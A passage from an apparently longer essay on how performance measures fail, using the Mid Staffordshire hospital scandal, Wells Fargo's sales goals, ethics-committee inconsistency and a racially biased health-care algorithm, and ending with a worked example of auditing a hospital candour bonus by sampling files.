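Many patients suffered terribly between 2005 and 2009 at a hospital in Stafford, in the English Midlands, run by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust. Francis (2013), in *Robert Francis QC's statement on publication of the Public Inquiry Report*, said that the public inquiry had considered evidence from over 250 witnesses and more than a million pages of documents. The inquiry followed an earlier one, also led by Francis, and an investigation by the Healthcare Commission, then the regulator of care quality.

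The trust's leaders watched waiting times, the budget and progress towards becoming a *foundation trust*, a status that gave successful hospitals more independence. The trust cut more than 150 posts to save £10 million, about 8 per cent of its turnover, in 2006–07. The Healthcare Commission found that finance, targets and foundation status dominated the board's discussions.

No target covered whether a patient could reach a glass of water. The public inquiry's report describes patients left in soiled bedclothes for long periods, patients who needed help to eat and did not get it, and untrained staff deciding how urgently people arriving in the emergency department needed care. None of this would necessarily have lengthened a waiting list or kept a patient in the emergency department for more than four hours.

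Patients, their families and many staff knew about the problems. In 2007 Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, complained that senior nurses were making staff falsify waiting times to hide waits of more than four hours. The trust mishandled her complaint, and she feared reprisals from colleagues. The Royal College of Surgeons reviewed the surgical department that year and described it as dysfunctional. Julie Bailey, whose mother died in the hospital in November 2007, founded a campaign group after the trust failed to answer her complaints.

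The hospital's mortality ratio should also have worried the board. In April 2007 the health information company Dr Foster published a standardised ratio of 127, which meant 27 per cent more deaths than its statistical model predicted from the patients' ages, illnesses and other characteristics. The trust concentrated on whether staff had recorded diagnoses correctly. This was reasonable to check, because recording errors can distort the ratio, but it became a reason to delay examining care on the wards. Francis later warned against converting the ratio into a number of avoidable deaths.

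Outside bodies didn't correct the board. Hospitals largely declared for themselves whether they met the national standards, and agencies tended to assume that somebody else was dealing with any problem. Monitor, the regulator of foundation trusts, granted the hospital foundation trust status in February 2008. The Healthcare Commission began its investigation the following month, after a series of mortality alerts. The causes Francis listed included ways of measuring compliance that did not focus on how a service affected patients, and a culture that gave good news more weight than bad.

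### The goods of nursing and the rewards of a hospital

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) offers an account of what the figures left out. MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever child who doesn't care for the game but wants sweets. The child gets some for playing and more for winning. As long as sweets are all he wants, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. In time, though, he may come to value the analysis, imagination and intensity that chess demands, and cheating would then deprive him of what he values.

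These are goods *internal* to chess, because people can achieve them only by playing chess or something very like it. Money, power and status are *external* goods, which people can also get in other ways. MacIntyre calls a complex cooperative activity with its own internal goods and standards of excellence a *practice*, and includes medicine and farming among his examples. Practices need institutions such as hospitals to survive, but institutions have to pursue money and status, so the institution that supports a practice always puts it at some risk.

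Nursing has internal goods of this kind. A nurse who notices that a frightened patient has stopped drinking, and finds out why, has done something excellent that may leave no trace in the records. The hospital gets nothing for it but gains status from a good waiting-time figure, so the unrecorded care is easiest to cut when staff are short. The multitask model also predicts this from incentives alone, but MacIntyre adds that people can lose the ability to see what they have stopped doing. Surrogation would have a similar effect.

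Professional judgement is at risk for the same reason. A good banker sometimes tells a customer that she doesn't need another account, but on the scorecard that conversation looked the same as a failure to sell. In Stafford, the Healthcare Commission heard that doctors had to leave seriously ill patients to treat people with minor complaints who were close to the four-hour limit. The doctors could tell who needed them more, but their judgement didn't count towards the target.

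MacIntyre holds that people without experience of a practice can't properly judge its internal goods, which suggests that only nurses should assess nurses. Stafford is a strong counterexample to the more sweeping versions of that idea. Francis found that some staff had come to tolerate poor care, while relatives with no training could see that patients' water was out of reach. Experienced nurses may be the best judges of excellent nursing, but people who aren't nurses can still recognise neglect.

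Outside inspection can also miss the quality of the work. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power examined the rapid spread of auditing in Britain, from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors can rarely observe the quality of care or teaching directly, so they tend to check whether the organisation has a system for controlling quality. The organisation then has to produce records that an auditor can check. In Power's account, this may go wrong if staff create the records for show while the real work continues unaffected, or if the demands of the audit reshape the work itself. Either way, a successful audit gives outsiders reassurance that the evidence may not justify.

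Both cases fit this description. Wells Fargo's auditors had access to information about the misconduct but did not think it was their job to ask what caused it, and they largely found the controls on sales effective. English regulators relied on a hospital's declaration that it met the standards. Power's argument is less convincing as a claim about audits in general, because a set of failures can't show how much misconduct other audits prevented. But it does explain how an organisation can have many checks and still not know what is happening to its customers or patients.

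Dismissal counts also omitted employees' reasons for cheating. Wells Fargo treated each offender as a dishonest individual and rarely asked why so many people were doing the same thing. Employees who cheated gave pressure to sell as their most common reason, ahead of bonuses. If the bank had recorded reasons as well as names, it might have had an early warning in 2004. Instead it responded with more training and more dismissals, both of which are easy to count.

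The damage to trust took longest to show. Customers rely on a bank not to use their names and money without permission, whether or not it costs them anything. Yet until 2015 the bank's managers thought that a fake account caused no "customer harm" if it led to no fees. If respect is a robust good, as Pettit argues, even customers whom the bank left alone lacked the respect they thought they had, because only luck in their choice of branch had protected them.

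The inquiry's 290 recommendations included the duty of candour that English hospitals now have. Francis wanted patients to hear the truth, and some trusts now report how many conversations took place within ten days.

### Whether bad management was to blame

One could object that measurement is the wrong thing to blame in both cases. Every English hospital had the four-hour target, but most did not neglect their patients as Stafford did, and England's targets for planned operations seem to have reduced waits without the damage that economists feared. The inquiry mainly blamed the trust's board, which failed to listen to patients and staff. At Wells Fargo, the suspected fake funding was concentrated in California and Arizona, where some regional managers pushed especially hard. One Los Angeles manager had branch managers run between lines of costumed colleagues to write their sales on a whiteboard.

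This shows that the same target does more harm under some managers than under others, but not that the target was harmless. Every January, Wells Fargo raised its daily sales goals in a campaign called "Jump into January". In every year the investigators examined from 2008 onwards, the funding rate for new accounts was lower in January than in that year's average month. Bad management doesn't easily explain the drop, since mostly the same people ran the branches in February. January customers may differ from others, but witnesses almost all agreed that the campaign had come to encourage bad behaviour.

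The longer trend supports the same conclusion. Allegations rose and the funding rate fell as the goals became harder to reach, and both improved after 2013, when the bank slowed the growth of the goals. The improvement is weaker evidence than the earlier decline, because the bank also began to watch its staff more closely at about that time.

Measures also affect who becomes a manager, which makes management and measurement hard to separate. Wells Fargo often promoted inexperienced bankers for their sales, so they became managers having learned that sales were what counted. Under a new regional head, Arizona rose from last to first in the sales rankings within two years, and the bank sent other leaders to study her methods. It dismissed her for cause in 2017. If the bank had replaced such managers without changing the rankings, it would probably have ended up with more like them. In Stafford,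 too, the inquiry attributed the board's failure in part to its focus on targets, finances and foundation status.

The objection is right that organisations shouldn't stop measuring. A mortality ratio helped to expose Stafford when complaints had not, and Wells Fargo could see from its funding rate for years that it was selling accounts people didn't use. The mortality ratio measures an outcome, and the funding rate is at least closer to what customers wanted than the number of sales is. Both organisations had these more informative figures but acted on the ones that brought rewards.

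The investigators concluded that Wells Fargo could definitively solve the problem only by abandoning sales goals, which it did soon after the 2016 settlements. But the funding rate had already been rising for three years under lower goals, passing 95 per cent by 2016. Perhaps a bank can keep sales goals if staff can meet them honestly and somebody checks what customers wanted. The funding rate alone can't show whether this is true, because staff had already learned how to fake it.

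## Designing an ethical measure and checking it in use

Experienced people often disagree about the same case. After Wells Fargo and Stafford, a hospital board might consider giving up counting and instead acting on what a few experienced people say about how honest the wards are. If it asks each of them about a different ward, it won't find out whether they disagree.

### Twelve committees and one application

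In Britain, medical research on patients needs approval from a research ethics committee, and a trial at many hospitals needs it from only one. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent an identical application to 12 committees without telling the members that it was a test. The trial would compare two common practices, stopping or continuing premature babies' milk feeds during a blood transfusion, and would enrol every eligible baby unless the parents opted out. Nine committees approved it, and three rejected it because they thought opt-out consent was invalid. Two committees chosen at random from the 12 would disagree 41 per cent of the time (27 of the 66 possible pairs), so whether a real trial is approved could depend heavily on which committee reviews it.

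In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) compared the minutes of these meetings with those from two similar exercises. In one exercise, 15 committees raised 130 different themes about a trial of Chinese herbal medicine, but only eight came up in more than half the committees. Trace and Kolstoe propose a consistency score, the share of a committee's themes that most other committees also raised. The average scores for the three exercises were between 0.23 and 0.35. A low score doesn't prove bad ethics, since a committee that raises an unusual point may be the only one to have noticed it. Trace and Kolstoe think some inconsistency is probably inevitable, but researchers can fairly complain if approval depends partly on luck.

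When experts make predictions, researchers can check who was right. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula, such as a tally of a prisoner's favourable and unfavourable characteristics. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, extended the comparison to 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the expert was clearly more accurate in 8. A clear difference was one like being right 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, reported that formulas were about 10 per cent more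 accurate on average.

In one early study, psychiatric staff predicted how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, using five grades from remission to no improvement. They were right for about 45 per cent of the patients, while a scale that combined 30 items was right for about 81 per cent. Many of those items were the staff's own impressions, some as vague as a judgement of personality type. The staff evidently noticed things that mattered, but the scale combined them better than they did. A hospital can likewise ask reviewers whether an explanation was clear and complete, then combine their answers by a fixed rule.

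These studies all had an outcome to check against, though. A parole board eventually learns whether the prisoner broke parole, whereas no later event settles whether a ward was honest. The evidence therefore supports treating like cases alike, but doesn't show that any formula for honesty is correct. A formula can also be biased, but its bias is easier to discover than a manager's, because anyone with access to the formula can change one detail of a case and see whether the score changes. A manager who marks a nurse down for her accent may not realize it, and the written appraisal won't reveal it.

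### Why officials count, and what O'Neill would have them do

Institutions adopt numbers for reasons besides accuracy, which may not be the main one. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to rules and counts when outsiders distrust their judgement. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), he gives the example of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed much of what economists now call cost-benefit analysis. A 1936 law allowed the Corps to build a flood-control project only if the benefits exceeded the costs. Electricity companies and railways, which saw public dams and canals as competition, attacked the Corps's estimates in Congress, so the engineers had to spell out their methods.

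The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice between them was to depend on whether the dam would do more for flood control or for irrigation. The agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers. They fought for more than a decade, and uniform methods came to seem the only way to avoid another such dispute.

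On this account, a number can settle a dispute without being accurate, because the parties need a procedure that neither side controls. They may lose information by adopting it. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that figures often mislead without an expert's interpretation. Regulators insisted on standard categories anyway, because they feared that investors would lose confidence in the accounts. Investors therefore got comparable figures but no opinion on whether the firm was sound. But the railways could attack the Corps' estimates only because the Corps had published some. An engineer's general impression would have been much harder to challenge.

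In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) objects that British schools, hospitals and universities are held to "performance indicators chosen for ease of measurement and control". This gives schools a reason to choose an easier exam board, even one with a worse syllabus. She prefers what she calls intelligent accountability, in which professionals explain their successes and failures to independent people who have the time and experience to assess the evidence.

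She adds that if targets and league tables worked, public trust should have risen, but reports of mistrust grew. This is her least convincing argument, because she also argues that polls are poor evidence of how much people trust. For example, people tell pollsters they don't trust hospital consultants, then complain when their operations are late.

Her positive proposal is much better, but ethics committees already come close to it. They are independent and include experts, yet they still split nine to three. Too little time may be part of the problem, since a committee typically considers about six studies in a four-hour meeting. For the hospital, it seems best to save informed judgement for a few cases, give the reviewers enough time, and have at least two of them read each case so that the board can see how often they agree.

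### Six steps and the evidence for them

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recommend using several metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people most affected. They support this advice with cases rather than trials. The steps below build on it, but the evidence for them is uneven. Experiments on surrogation support using several measures, at least to stop managers confusing a score with the goal, and there is good evidence that reviewing cases can expose a bad proxy. Keeping an indicator unrewarded, separating learning from reward, and setting a revision date are advice based on how measures have failed, which is weaker support than a comparison of hospitals that did and didn't adopt them.

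**The board should write down the property and the intended use before choosing metrics.** If it begins with the data it already has, it will probably end up measuring whatever the computer system records. *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023) proposes a scorecard for AI systems that begins with the goal of the field, such as health care, before selecting metrics. The hospital might write that it wants to measure whether patients learn the truth after a serious error, so that it can decide which staff need training. Patients should help write this statement, since they may care about something the managers overlooked, such as hearing the news from the surgeon in person.

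**It helps to use several proxies that fail in different ways.** The share of letters sent on time and the share sent at all both depend on staff recording the error, so staff can evade both by hiding it. Telephoning a random sample of former patients doesn't depend on those records, though some patients will have forgotten what they heard or never have known that anything went wrong. Thomas and Uminsky cite a case from English emergency departments. Official figures showed that staff saw 90 per cent of patients within four hours, but in a survey only 69 per cent of patients said they had been seen in that time. Some of the gap may come from patients misjudging their wait rather than from gaming, but the official figure alone would have given nobody a reason to investigate.

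Thomas and Uminsky also advise against combining the metrics into one score, which would hide this kind of disagreement. But keeping the metrics separate means people have to interpret several figures at once, and *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) warns that this is difficult without expertise. The board should therefore decide in advance who will investigate when the proxies conflict.

**One indicator should stay unrewarded**, because measures tend to become less reliable once they are used as targets (Goodhart's law). If the letter count rises after the bonus and the results of the telephone calls don't, the board has a warning that the letters may no longer track honesty. Wells Fargo's funding rate could have served as this kind of check, but the bank tied managers' bonuses to it and staff learned to fake it. The indicator has to stay out of informal appraisals too, because a ward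 manager who hears about it from her boss every month will treat it as a target.

A hospital should review a random sample of cases in full. Random selection prevents wards from offering their best files, and a full reading can reveal problems that nobody thought to count. This takes less work than it sounds, because in a large hospital the precision of an estimate depends almost entirely on the number of files sampled. A sample of 50 files is nearly as informative about 40,000 cases as about 4,000.

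**Measurement for learning should be separate from measurement for reward.** Staff are less likely to admit mistakes if doing so costs them money. The Health Research Authority, which oversees England's research ethics committees, sends the same application to around 20 committees a few times a year, shows them how their reviews compared, and uses the results for guidance and training. Trace and Kolstoe found these exercises effective at identifying inconsistency, but that doesn't show whether they reduce it.

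**A measure should have a revision date.** Staff adapt to it, and value capture can make people reluctant to give it up. If the letter count expires after two years unless the board renews it, its supporters have to show that it still works. The board should also decide at the start what finding would make it drop the measure, because by the renewal date too many people will have a stake in the answer.

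### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is a well-documented audit of a bad proxy. It examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this type were applied to roughly 200 million people a year. The audit used the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients in roughly the top 3 per cent of scores for the extra care, and asked doctors to consider others in the top 45 per cent.

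The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, which seems a sensible proxy because sicker people usually need more care. It didn't use race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Someone who checked the algorithm only against costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

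Obermeyer and colleagues checked the risk score against patients' illness. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia at the same score. An accurate forecast of spending underestimated their needs because the hospital's Black patients generated $1,801 less in annual costs than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons for this difference, including barriers that poorer patients face, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those above the threshold, but would have made up 46.5 per cent if equally ill patients had had an equal chance of reaching it.

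The researchers trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, each to predict a different outcome, to see how much the choice of proxy mattered. The table describes the patients in the top 3 per cent of each algorithm's scores.

| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs (%) | Share of all active chronic conditions (%) | Black patients in the group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
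| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

All three algorithms are reasonable by the usual standards of prediction, but predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubles the share of Black patients who would get help. A hospital that compared only the algorithms' accuracy would have had little reason to notice this difference.

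Doctors' judgement didn't correct much of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent. This is some evidence against relying on experienced staff to make up for a bad proxy, though the doctors also had to consider practical matters that the simulation left out.

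The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried changing only what the algorithm predicted, to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. In 2019 they were working on a further version for future use. The 84 per cent figure is about predictions, so it doesn't show how many more Black patients later received extra care.

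Illness records are also a proxy. Thomas and Uminsky describe an earlier attempt to predict strokes from medical records, in which a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy appeared to be among the strongest predictors. The model mostly identified people who use a lot of health care, because a stroke enters the records only if the patient sees a doctor and is diagnosed. Counts of chronic conditions have the same weakness. If Black patients were less likely to be diagnosed, the true gap in health was larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8. The blood tests and blood pressure readings were a useful second check because they don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis, although the patient still has to come in to be tested.

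### Fifty files at the hospital

Suppose the hospital's staff had recorded 200 serious errors and sent 60 per cent of the letters on time in the year before the bonus, then recorded 120 serious errors and sent 95 per cent on time in the year after.

The board can work out the number of prompt letters before opening any files. The hospital used to send them for 60 per cent of 200 recorded errors, which is 120 letters, and now sends them for 95 per cent of 120 recorded errors, which is 114. The percentage rose, despite six fewer prompt letters, because the number of recorded errors fell. Care may have become safer, or staff may have stopped recording errors, and the figures can't distinguish these explanations.

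The board therefore asks two experienced clinicians from another hospital to look for errors that staff should have recorded. They start with 400 files from the second year that contain a warning sign, such as an unplanned second operation or a complaint, but no recorded serious error. They draw 50 at random, read them in full and find an unrecorded serious error in 10.

Ten out of 50 is 20 per cent, which suggests about 80 unrecorded errors among the 400 files. The sample is small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from roughly 40 to 135. If nobody sent a letter about an unrecorded error, the hospital sent prompt letters for 114 of about 200 serious errors, or 57 per cent. Across the interval, that share ranges from 45 to 71 per cent. So the board can be confident that the 95 per cent figure for prompt letters is far too high, and it should stop paying bonuses based on it.

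The estimate also depends on the reviewers' judgement. If the two reviewers agree on only 7 of the 10 errors, the estimate is 56 unrecorded errors and the share is 65 per cent. The board should publish that figure as well. The review would miss an error if staff left every trace of it out of the file, or if the file had no warning sign, so the true number of unrecorded errors may be higher.

The 60 per cent covers only recorded errors, and staff may have failed to record errors before the bonus too, so we can't conclude from the change to 57 per cent that candour fell slightly. The next table shows how much those unrecorded errors could affect the comparison.

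| Unrecorded errors before the bonus | All serious errors before | Prompt letters before (%) | Prompt letters after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 60 | 57 |
| 40 | 240 | 50 | 57 |
| 80 | 280 | 43 | 57 |

If staff missed more than about 10 errors in the first year, the share of patients who got a prompt letter rose. In the last row, care also became safer, since the total number of serious errors fell from 280 to 200. The board can estimate how many errors staff missed in the first year by having the same clinicians review 50 comparable files from that year, mixed in with the others so that they don't know which year each file is from. If they found only 2 unrecorded errors in those files, compared with 10 in the second year's, under-recording would probably have increased. A difference that large in either direction would arise by chance about 3 times in 100 if the rate had stayed the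 same. The bonus might not be the cause, though. A new records system could have had the same effect, and to rule that out the board would need to compare wards with and without the bonus.

The review can't identify dishonest wards either. If the 50 files came equally from ten wards, a ward that missed errors at the average rate of 20 per cent would still have about a one in three chance of a clean result in its five files (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The board also can't tell from an unrecorded error why nobody recorded it. One nurse may have wanted to protect the bonus, while another may not have known that the injury counted as serious. The first problem requires changing the bonus and the second requires training, so the board should ask the staff involved, and promise beforehand not to punish anyone for an honest answer.

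This arithmetic doesn't show whether the 114 prompt letters were true. To find out, the clinicians would have to compare a sample of the letters with the medical notes, then call the patients and ask what they had understood.
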